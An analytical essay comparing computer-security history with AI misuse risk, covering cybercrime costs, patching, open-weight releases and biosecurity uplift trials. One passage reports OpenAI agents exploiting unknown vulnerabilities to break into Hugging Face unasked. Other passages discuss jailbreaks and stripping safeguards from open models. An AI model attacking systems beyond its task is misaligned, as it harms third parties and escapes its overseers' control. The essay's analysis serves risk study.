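The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes, including unreported losses, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is 7.1 times the FBI's figure. The ratio is the same for cryptocurrency losses alone, so the federation seems to have applied a single estimate of under-reporting to every type of loss. But companies hit by ransomware and victims of romance scams probably report at different rates.

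In Britain, 43 per cent of businesses said they had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year, according to the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025) from DSIT, the government's technology department. Most of these incidents were minor. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), written for the same department, counts only attacks that had a harmful result and cost at least £500. It estimates that these attacks cost businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. KPMG calls this estimate "indicative only", mainly because its cost data come from the United States.

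KPMG's total is probably also too low because it used a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very expensive attacks. That is reasonable for describing a typical attack, but not for estimating a total. Suppose nine attacks cost £10,000 each and a tenth costs £10 million. Together they cost £10.09 million, but their geometric mean is about £20,000, and ten times that is only £200,000. *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the September 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which would equal 13 per cent of KPMG's annual total.

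*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) estimates what each kind of cybercrime costs a typical citizen per year. It does not give a single total, because that would mix very different crimes.

| Kind of cost | Dollars or euros per citizen per year |
|---|---|
| Old offences now committed by computer, such as tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds |
| Payment fraud and similar crimes, whose methods computers have transformed | Tens |
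| New crimes that exist only because of computers | Tens of cents |
| Defence against payment fraud and the new crimes | Tens |

These figures are far below some commercial estimates. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions a company's forecast of $6 trillion in damage by 2021, which would be about $770 for every person on earth.

The 2019 study also found that the overall pattern of cybercrime had barely changed since the first edition in 2012, although phones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, but payments had grown even faster. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that society should spend less on anticipating cybercrime, for example on antivirus software, and more on responding to it, especially by catching criminals.

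High spending on defence is not necessarily wasteful. A town may spend more on its fire brigade than it loses to fires because the brigade puts them out early. Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on how much crime it prevented, which nobody has measured. The study is also seven years old.

All these estimates are uncertain, but even the highest official one is a small share of national income. The benefits of computing very probably outweigh the losses.

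### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 show how much damage can happen in a few weeks. In May, the ransomware worm WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Its makers used a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had published. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address he had found in the worm's code. He learned only afterwards that the worm shut itself down if that address responded.

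NotPetya followed in June. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so companies received it through the same channel that brought them patches. Inside a network it also collected passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the Windows patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back.

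*Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a set of slides by a co-author of the 2019 study, puts the combined losses at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. Clayton warns that early figures can be far too high. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, first announced a loss of $255 million and later reduced the figure to $84 million. Yet the shipping company Maersk estimated its own NotPetya losses at $200 million to $300 million, according to the security company ImmuniWeb, and the White House put the total for NotPetya at about $10 billion. The estimates differ at least fivefold, even though these attacks were among the most closely studied in history.

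Even $10 billion is small compared with what the world's businesses gain from computers. Computing does much worse when judged by whether people took reasonable precautions. Many of WannaCry's victims could have avoided it by installing a free patch that had been available for eight weeks, although this may have been harder for organisations with old or specialised equipment.

### Who pays for a failure?

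Anderson traced many such lapses to incentives. His main example in 2001 was cash machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible, so banks there became careless. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

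The same problem affects people who use the internet. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that someone might spend $100 to protect her own computer from attack, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Software makers have also had reasons to neglect security. In a market where the first popular product tends to win, a maker gains by releasing early and fixing flaws later, while its customers suffer the harm those flaws cause.

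Insurance and government support spread some losses, though not predictably. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from Zurich Insurance after NotPetya, and Zurich refused, partly because it considered the attack an act of war. They settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms. After the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a loan of £1.5 billion, so taxpayers took on part of the risk. Individuals rarely get such help. People aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion to the FBI in 2025, more than a third of all reported losses and about $38,000 per complaint.

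Software licences have traditionally disclaimed most responsibility for such losses. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, partly changes this by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A maker may also be liable for failing to supply a security update.

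The directive covers only individuals, and only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, harm to property and the loss of private data. It would not have compensated Maersk for its stranded containers, and it does not cover purely financial losses like the pensioner's. It gives makers a stronger reason to prevent dangerous failures, but victims would still bear most of the losses in the official figures.

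### Why most people escape harm

Many people neglect even basic security precautions, and most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that there would be far more victims if a system were only as strong as its weakest link, as security specialists often say. They suggest that most people escape harm because a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, so the money from the few attacks that succeed has to cover the cost of the many that fail.

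Their example is that a few people use their dog's name to protect their bank accounts. Suppose a criminal needs $5 worth of time to find out the name of one person's dog, and that for one person in a thousand the name opens an account holding $2,000. He would gain an average of $2 per person, so he would lose $3 on each, or $3 million on a million people. The thousand careless customers among them are safe because he can't tell who they are.

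*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, separates attacks like this one, which take effort for every victim, from *scalable* attacks such as mass e-mails, which cost almost the same however many people receive them. An attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims who are unusually rich and easy to recognise. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that protecting against every possible attack makes sense for a system that must never fail, but not for the ordinary internet user.

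The theory fits what people observe, but it does not measure how many attacks never happen because they would be unprofitable. It also covers only attackers who want money, whereas NotPetya's makers wanted to do damage.

If the theory is right, an imperfect defence can still be useful. A sandbox that an expert can escape in a month still protects ordinary people if a month of the expert's time costs more than their accounts contain. Exploit prices suggest that the defences of the best-protected products work this way. The dealer Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a complete set of exploits against an iPhone and up to $3 million for one against Chrome, according to *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog by lucavauda. An attacker needs a set to defeat several layers of defence. The prices also reflect how much governments will pay, so they overstate the effect of the defences by an unknown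 amount.

The decline of SQL injection and of memory errors in Android is more direct evidence, since both followed changes that removed the cause. But some crimes declined for other reasons. Clayton reports that the worldwide cost of telecoms fraud fell from $40 billion to $29.2 billion over several years, as phone calls became cheaper and less worth stealing. He credits chip cards and better transaction analysis with limiting payment fraud.

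Criminals may also have turned to deceiving people because software became harder to attack. In that case, the methods worked as intended but didn't reduce total losses by much. Or fraud may pay better than hacking, however secure the software is. We can't observe the past thirty years without patches, so we can't be sure which explanation is right. The methods probably explain much of why mass break-ins on phones and browsers are rare, but very little of the overall level of crime.

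### The conditions behind the outcome

Computing's safety record also depended partly on circumstances that its engineers did not create. Few people could find a new vulnerability and turn it into a working exploit, and many of those who could had well-paid, lawful jobs. Most incidents caused financial losses or delays rather than deaths, but failures of AI models may not be limited in this way. Victims could also usually recover before the next attack. After NotPetya, for example, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while its staff used manual processes to keep ships moving.

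Florêncio and Herley's argument depends most on the shortage of skill, which keeps each attack expensive. If software could find out a dog's name for 5 cents, the criminal in the example would gain $1.95 per person instead of losing $3. The same thousand careless customers would then be in danger, even though they had done nothing differently. In lucavauda's view, once costs fall by a factor of a thousand, attackers stop choosing their targets carefully and just try more often.

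### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic said the model could turn the vulnerabilities it found into exploits without expert help. It reported thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to a news report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*.

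The clearest result comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them all, as Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* For comparison, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD over the seven and a half years that Ozment and Schechter studied. The programs and counting methods differ, but Mozilla had a very large number of flaws to fix at once, in a program that experts had searched for two decades.

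Sceptics doubt that Mythos itself marks a sudden change. Schneier points out that the model is very expensive to run, that Anthropic may not have had enough computers for a general release, and that hints of dangerous abilities could raise the company's valuation. The UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, about as capable. Aisle, a security company, reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, but it gave the models the relevant parts of the code, and finding those parts is much of the work.

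These objections make Anthropic's announcement less remarkable but the wider problem more serious, because keeping Mythos from the public does little to keep hacking skill scarce if cheaper models can do similar work. Schneier expects AI companies' monitoring for misuse to matter less as people run powerful models on their own machines. In July, OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Hacking skill is clearly less scarce than it was, though the prices for iPhone exploits suggest that the hardest targets still require rare expertise.

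### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mozilla has paid engineers and an automatic update service. Many other projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each bug report before they can fix anything. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data transfer program used in a great many products, announced the end of their bug bounty because too many people were sending worthless reports written by AI. Better models should produce fewer false reports, but maintainers will still have to fix each real bug, test the fix and release it.

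Administrators then have to install the fixes that maintainers release. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. In its 2025 report on data breaches, Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the vulnerabilities it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median repair took 32 days. Attackers were therefore already faster than many defenders before Mythos.

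A Linux vulnerability called Copy.Fail gave defenders no time between its publication and the release of a working exploit. It lets any program on a computer, even one with very few permissions, take complete control. The security company Theori published it on 29 April 2026 together with an exploit that worked on most major versions of Linux. The kernel's developers had added a fix on 1 April, but the organisations that distribute Linux were still delivering it to users on 12 May. Copy.Fail can also defeat sandboxes that rely on the shared kernel to keep programs apart, including some that hold AI agents. The usual default settings do not block it, so administrators who cannot yet install the fix have to add their own filter.

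Large companies have a backlog as well. One reader of Schneier's essay wrote that his organisation was "already crushed by thousands of outstanding vulns" and could not install fixes as fast as people discovered flaws. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of how common this is, but Verizon's figures suggest that other organisations have the same problem.

### Will defenders gain in the end?

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan say AI will favour "the defense eventually, probably". They think there may first be a few years of constant hacks. In the long run, developers would use AI to find flaws before releasing a program, and a flaw they remove is gone for good. In the short run, attackers can use the same models on existing software, and Schneier thinks finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it.

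An old calculation by Anderson helps show why the advantage might shift between attackers and defenders. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only 1 per cent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, ten times what his assumptions imply.) The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so he usually wins with a tiny fraction of the defender's effort.

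Now suppose AI multiplies the testing on both sides by the same factor.

| Increase in testing | Flaws the attacker finds in a year | Chance that the defender finds any given flaw | Attacker's flaws that the defender misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | Fewer than 1 |

At first the attacker gains, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After a hundredfold increase, the defender has found so many flaws that further testing helps the defender more than the attacker. Schneier describes this dangerous transition, but nobody knows how many flaws real programs contain or where the world now falls in the table.

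The calculation assumes that the defender fixes everything she finds, that every user installs the fixes at once, and that new versions add no flaws. None of these assumptions is safe. Schneier is less confident that AI will patch flaws well than that it will find them, because a good repair requires a broader understanding of the program. He also notes that AI-written code is generally full of vulnerabilities now, though he expects it to improve.

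The last column of the table doesn't apply to a device that never receives patches. After a thousandfold increase in testing, an attacker can choose from all 1,000 flaws. Schneier and Raghavan therefore expect phones, browsers and major internet services to do well, and worry about cars, refrigerators, electrical transformers and old banking systems. They recommend putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that industries with strict safety rules also have to complete a long approval process before they can install an existing fix. He expects the rules to change, but only over years.

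## Who is harmed when an AI model fails, and can the harm be undone?

If a criminal writes a program that steals passwords and runs it on his laptop, nobody reports a flaw in the laptop, because it did what its user told it to do, as its maker intended. If he asks a chatbot to write the same program and it does, many people will say the chatbot has failed. Its developer will probably agree and try to prevent it from happening again.

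### Responsibility for misuse

In a *malfunction*, a system fails the person who uses it, as when a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine. In *misuse*, the system does what its user wants and someone else suffers. Computer makers gradually accepted some responsibility for malfunctions, but left misuse mostly to the police, the banks and the owners of the machines under attack. People expect AI developers to deal with both, so a developer has to guess what users will do with an answer and train its model to refuse some requests it could fulfil.

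In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can fully meet this demand, and compare the attempt to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write a persuasive e-mail to a company's employee. A marketing department might ask for much the same e-mail. It becomes part of a crime only through the criminal's other steps, such as collecting the employee's personal details and using the password she gives away, and the model has no information about those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences in mail filters, browsers and operating systems. They still see some value in training models to refuse, because it hinders casual offenders. Educated Guesswork, in a paper on AI security policy, similarly considers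 it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models.

Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that restricting models is unfair because it burdens the companies that build a tool and the public that uses it, rather than the people who do harm with it. The United States has faced this choice before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

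But the demand is more reasonable for a model than for a laptop. The laptop's owner had to know how to write his program or find somebody who did, whereas a model can supply that knowledge. The developer of a hosted model also receives every request on its own servers, while a laptop's maker never sees what its customers run. Expectations of manufacturers can also change. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's job.

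Some general-purpose machines already block particular uses; many colour photocopiers, for example, detect banknotes and will not copy them. This works because a banknote looks the same whatever the customer's motive, and hardly any honest customer needs a copy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a similar argument about AI, that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them more efficiently than anyone else. On that reasoning, it is fair to expect a model to refuse to give complete instructions for a chemical weapon, but not to expect it never to help a fraudster write an e-mail.

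Many requests for help with biology are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report by The Guardian. One case involved plans to alter a bird flu virus. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a developer cannot tell the purpose from the request alone. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra recommends deciding who counts as a legitimate user and giving those people the most powerful tools. Scientists already control access to human genome data in this way. The developer can then check the person instead of guessing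 at motives from the text, but only if it controls access to the model.

### When the victim cannot install the patch

A software patch usually protects the person who installs it. Zingg and colleagues point out that this gives people a selfish reason to install patches, and that every installation leaves attackers with fewer targets. A vendor can add pressure with intrusive warnings or by blocking the program from running until its owner updates it.

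If someone uses a jailbroken model to help make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. The attacker will not install the repair, and honest users installing it does not help the victims, because the danger did not come from those users.

| Failure | Who is harmed | Who has to make or install the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged picture takes over the picture viewer | The viewer's owner | The same owner |
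| A criminal uses a stranger's computer to attack a shop | The shop | The stranger |
| A web page hijacks a user's e-mail agent | The user and the people she writes to | The developer or the user |
| Someone jailbreaks a hosted model | Whoever he attacks | The developer |
| Someone jailbreaks his own copy of an open-weight model | Whoever he attacks | The attacker |

The second row is Hal Varian's old problem that computer owners have little reason to protect strangers. Owners do not always act even when they would be protecting themselves. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) describes getting organisations to install patches as a decades-old problem. Still, the owner in the second row has no objection to the repair, and his internet provider can disconnect him if he ignores it. The attacker in the last row wants the flaw to remain, but the developer of a hosted model can apply a repair, if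 it can find one, without the attacker's consent.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy and withdraw the licence, but neither step affects the copies other people have downloaded. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the developer has to check the model's security before release, assuming that attackers will tamper with it.

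Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. Guerra called removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". So if an open-weight model refuses every dangerous question in a test, we still learn little about what an attacker could get from it.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, tested versions of it after removing their tendency to refuse requests. These versions produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none that the developers examined was sufficient for making a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. The developers judged the model safe to release. They did not test for biological weapons, reasoning that making them requires specialised equipment and that the question matters less for a medium-sized model.

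The permanence of an open-weight release also has advantages. RAND calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support research and let organisations avoid depending on another company. Zingg and colleagues mention that US export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nobody can cut off users who have the weights on their own machines, and that applies to terrorists as well as hospital researchers.

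Developers sometimes defend releasing a model by pointing to its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already get. If an equally helpful model is already available for download, another may add little danger. This argument is sound for a single release, but many small additions can add up to a large one. Since nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

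### Failures that people can learn from

Computer security improved largely through failures. An attack revealed a weakness, people repaired it, and the next attacker had to find another. This method works only if people survive the failure and can still learn from it. Someone has to notice the failure and trace its cause. The damage has to stop before it overwhelms the people who would make the repairs, and they have to be able to change whatever failed before it fails the same way again.

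The Morris worm met all of these conditions. So did the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

If someone plans a poisoning with a model running on his own computer, the developer gets no record of his questions, so the plot may go unnoticed until people are poisoned. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether the model made a difference. Indian police, for example, investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to find information about making ricin, a deadly poison. According to Digi24, it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

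Narayanan and Kapoor compare how easily harm can be traced to a product in two other industries. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the accident to the product, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, so the companies have had less reason to change. Harm from some uses of AI will probably be easy to trace, as it is with vehicles, while harm from others will be disputed, as it is with social media.

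An epidemic also keeps spreading after the police have seized the computer involved. Doctors may eventually stop it with vaccines and treatment, and governments may learn a great deal from it, but the deaths cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large trial of AI in biology applies this reasoning to release decisions. A company can release a hosted model, test it more thoroughly afterwards and tighten its safeguards if the results are bad. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The researcher says this approach fails if the company cannot reverse the release, if the possible harm in the meantime is too great, or if the next thorough test is too far away.

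### Equal expected losses, different records

A good safety record can be misleading. One imaginary technology causes 1,000 incidents a year, each costing $10 million, for a total of $10 billion. Another has a 1 per cent chance each year of a single disaster costing $1 trillion, about a hundred times the White House's estimate for NotPetya. Its expected cost is also $10 billion a year, but it would probably go decades without a disaster.

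After 20 years, the first technology has caused about 20,000 incidents. Insurers can price the risk, and engineers can see which repairs work. If a new safeguard cuts the yearly count from about 1,000 to 500, the drop is far larger than chance would explain.

The second technology, with a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster, has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of going 20 years without one. If the annual risk were 5 per cent, the chance would still be 36 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above about 14 per cent, so the expected loss could still be as high as $140 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent would make no visible difference for decades.

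General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 53 per cent, and for most of that time the models were much weaker than today's. The many small incidents in those years do not make up for the short record, because we can learn very little about the chance of an artificial epidemic from the number of fraudulent e-mails. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, which is reassuring but only weak evidence about the next few years.

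Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 1 per cent because an insurer can calculate the probability of a car accident from millions of similar accidents, but no comparable set of past events exists for AI disasters. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody knows the true figure, so the example is hypothetical. But the lack of a reliable estimate does not make the risk small, and the point about clean records holds for a wide range of figures.

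People can sometimes learn about a disaster without suffering it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Astronomers settled the question by taking further measurements. Controlled trials of dangerous abilities could help in a similar way with AI, although people's intentions and skills are much harder to predict than an asteroid's path.

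### Resilience or evidence before release?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They doubt that anyone can identify most of AI's risks before people use it. They also think attempts to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands will fail. Many organisations know how to build such models, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Controls on nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no such bottleneck. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would eventually have to restrict open-weight models and decide which research people may publish. One theft or one cheaper training method could still defeat these restrictions, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

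Computer security is the main precedent. Companies responded to worms by paying for bug reports, testing their software automatically, and improving browsers and patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. *Fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of damaged inputs, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download one, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

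Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change caused some harm, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and want governments to help such organisations find their weaknesses. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI is different because it develops abilities its developers do not expect, and that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

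The computing precedent best supports resilience where victims can recover. A shop whose website goes down for a day can reopen and patch its server before the next attack. Resilience against worse harms has to be built before they happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested too little in it. Building it requires many agencies to cooperate for years, while issuing an order to a few companies takes only one decision.

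Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science story listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

The alternative is to ask for evidence of safety before release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to make one, so regulators don't have to wait for an accident. A *capability threshold* is narrower. The developer commits in advance to adding safeguards or withholding the model if it reaches a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published frameworks of this kind.

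Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, give an example of a threshold test in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They measured *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a person can already do with other public tools.

1. They recruited people with limited relevant education and gave each a fictional attacker's identity and target. The scenarios concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties.
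2. Some participants wrote a plan with a search engine alone, and others wrote one with the model.
3. Some of those who had started with the search engine revised their plans the next day with the model's help.
4. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They judged their accuracy and completeness and how likely they were to succeed.

The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Their results informed decisions about safeguards and release. But the exercise tested planning, and a plan that experts rate highly can still fail in practice. The exercise is also hard to compare with other companies' tests. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier review in which no model report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

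A threshold also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, so a developer that passes all its own tests may still have missed one. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strong for these unforeseen dangers, because a hospital with spare beds can treat the victims of an attack that no tester imagined.

The two positions overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. METR's essay, which supports more testing, recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial proves the safeguards are needed. The positions differ most over what to do when the evidence is uncertain and a release would be permanent.

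### What trials have found about biological misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of biological weapons real but not specific to AI, because a good deal of information is already on the internet. They prefer to control access to dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would work whether the attacker had learned from a model or a textbook. RAND's Guerra agrees that getting information is only one small step, since an attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. But she also wants safeguards on models, along with screening, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that can identify the attacker. She thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme.

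The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

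Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped with individual tasks. In a later analysis of the combined results, success at a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with the models (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

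The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. So few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of participants to succeed without models and 27 per cent with them.

Participants also had some advantages over a real attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain restricted materials. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

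In November 2026 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered a different explanation for the low success rate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at one task that required participants to choose materials and a method before doing the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them lacked practical skill. According to their notebooks, however, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 41 per cent of those 29 succeeded.

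Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but the 41 per cent may be too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Better advice might therefore help the rest less. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

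People's lack of laboratory experience may protect against biological misuse less than hoped. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to such misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their claim is informed opinion, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than a measurement.

Models help much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biological questions and computing tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The difference between this result and the laboratory trial's suggests that a high score on written questions does not reliably predict what someone can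 make.

The newest trial is much smaller. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developers gave 20 novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so two people account for Kimi's entire average. The result is not statistically significant, according to the report.

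Even a clear result would have shown only the marginal risk, which is whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi. The trial had no group that used only a search engine, so it could not show whether either model helped more than the internet does. Like Amazon's study, it tested plans, not laboratory work.

All these trials tested people with little training, who may not be the most worrying users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test many more biological designs. Experts can also ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. But they are harder to recruit, and studies of expert teams are likely to be much harder to run, according to METR's essay.

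It is also uncertain how much a given uplift would raise the risk of an actual outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of judgement, and no set of past attacks exists to check it against.

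### What each side would have to show

Those who rely on resilience need to show that the defences outside the model hold even when an attacker can get all the advice he wants from it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having trusted experts use AI to try to get past the controls. If DNA suppliers stop nearly all the dangerous orders in such tests, a model's advice matters much less. The tests would have to include people with laboratory training, and the defences would have to be in place before dangerous abilities spread. If open-weight models are only months behind the best models, governments have little time to build these defences.

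Those who want evidence before release need to show that the models they would withhold add substantially to what people can already do with the internet and existing downloads. That requires laboratory trials with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. Active Site spent $1.9 million on its 2025 trial, an amount a large developer can afford. Timing is a bigger problem because four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR's essay therefore proposes about two such trials a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between.

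Supporters of restrictions also need to show that a delay would achieve something, such as giving DNA suppliers time to improve their screening, and to state where the restrictions would stop. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether these supporters would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers may work. Without a stated limit, a rule that at first covers a few dangerous abilities could expand each time models improve.

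A test before release may also miss abilities that appear later. According to METR's essay, other people can take months to develop tools that make a model more useful. If a later test finds a serious danger, the developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people.
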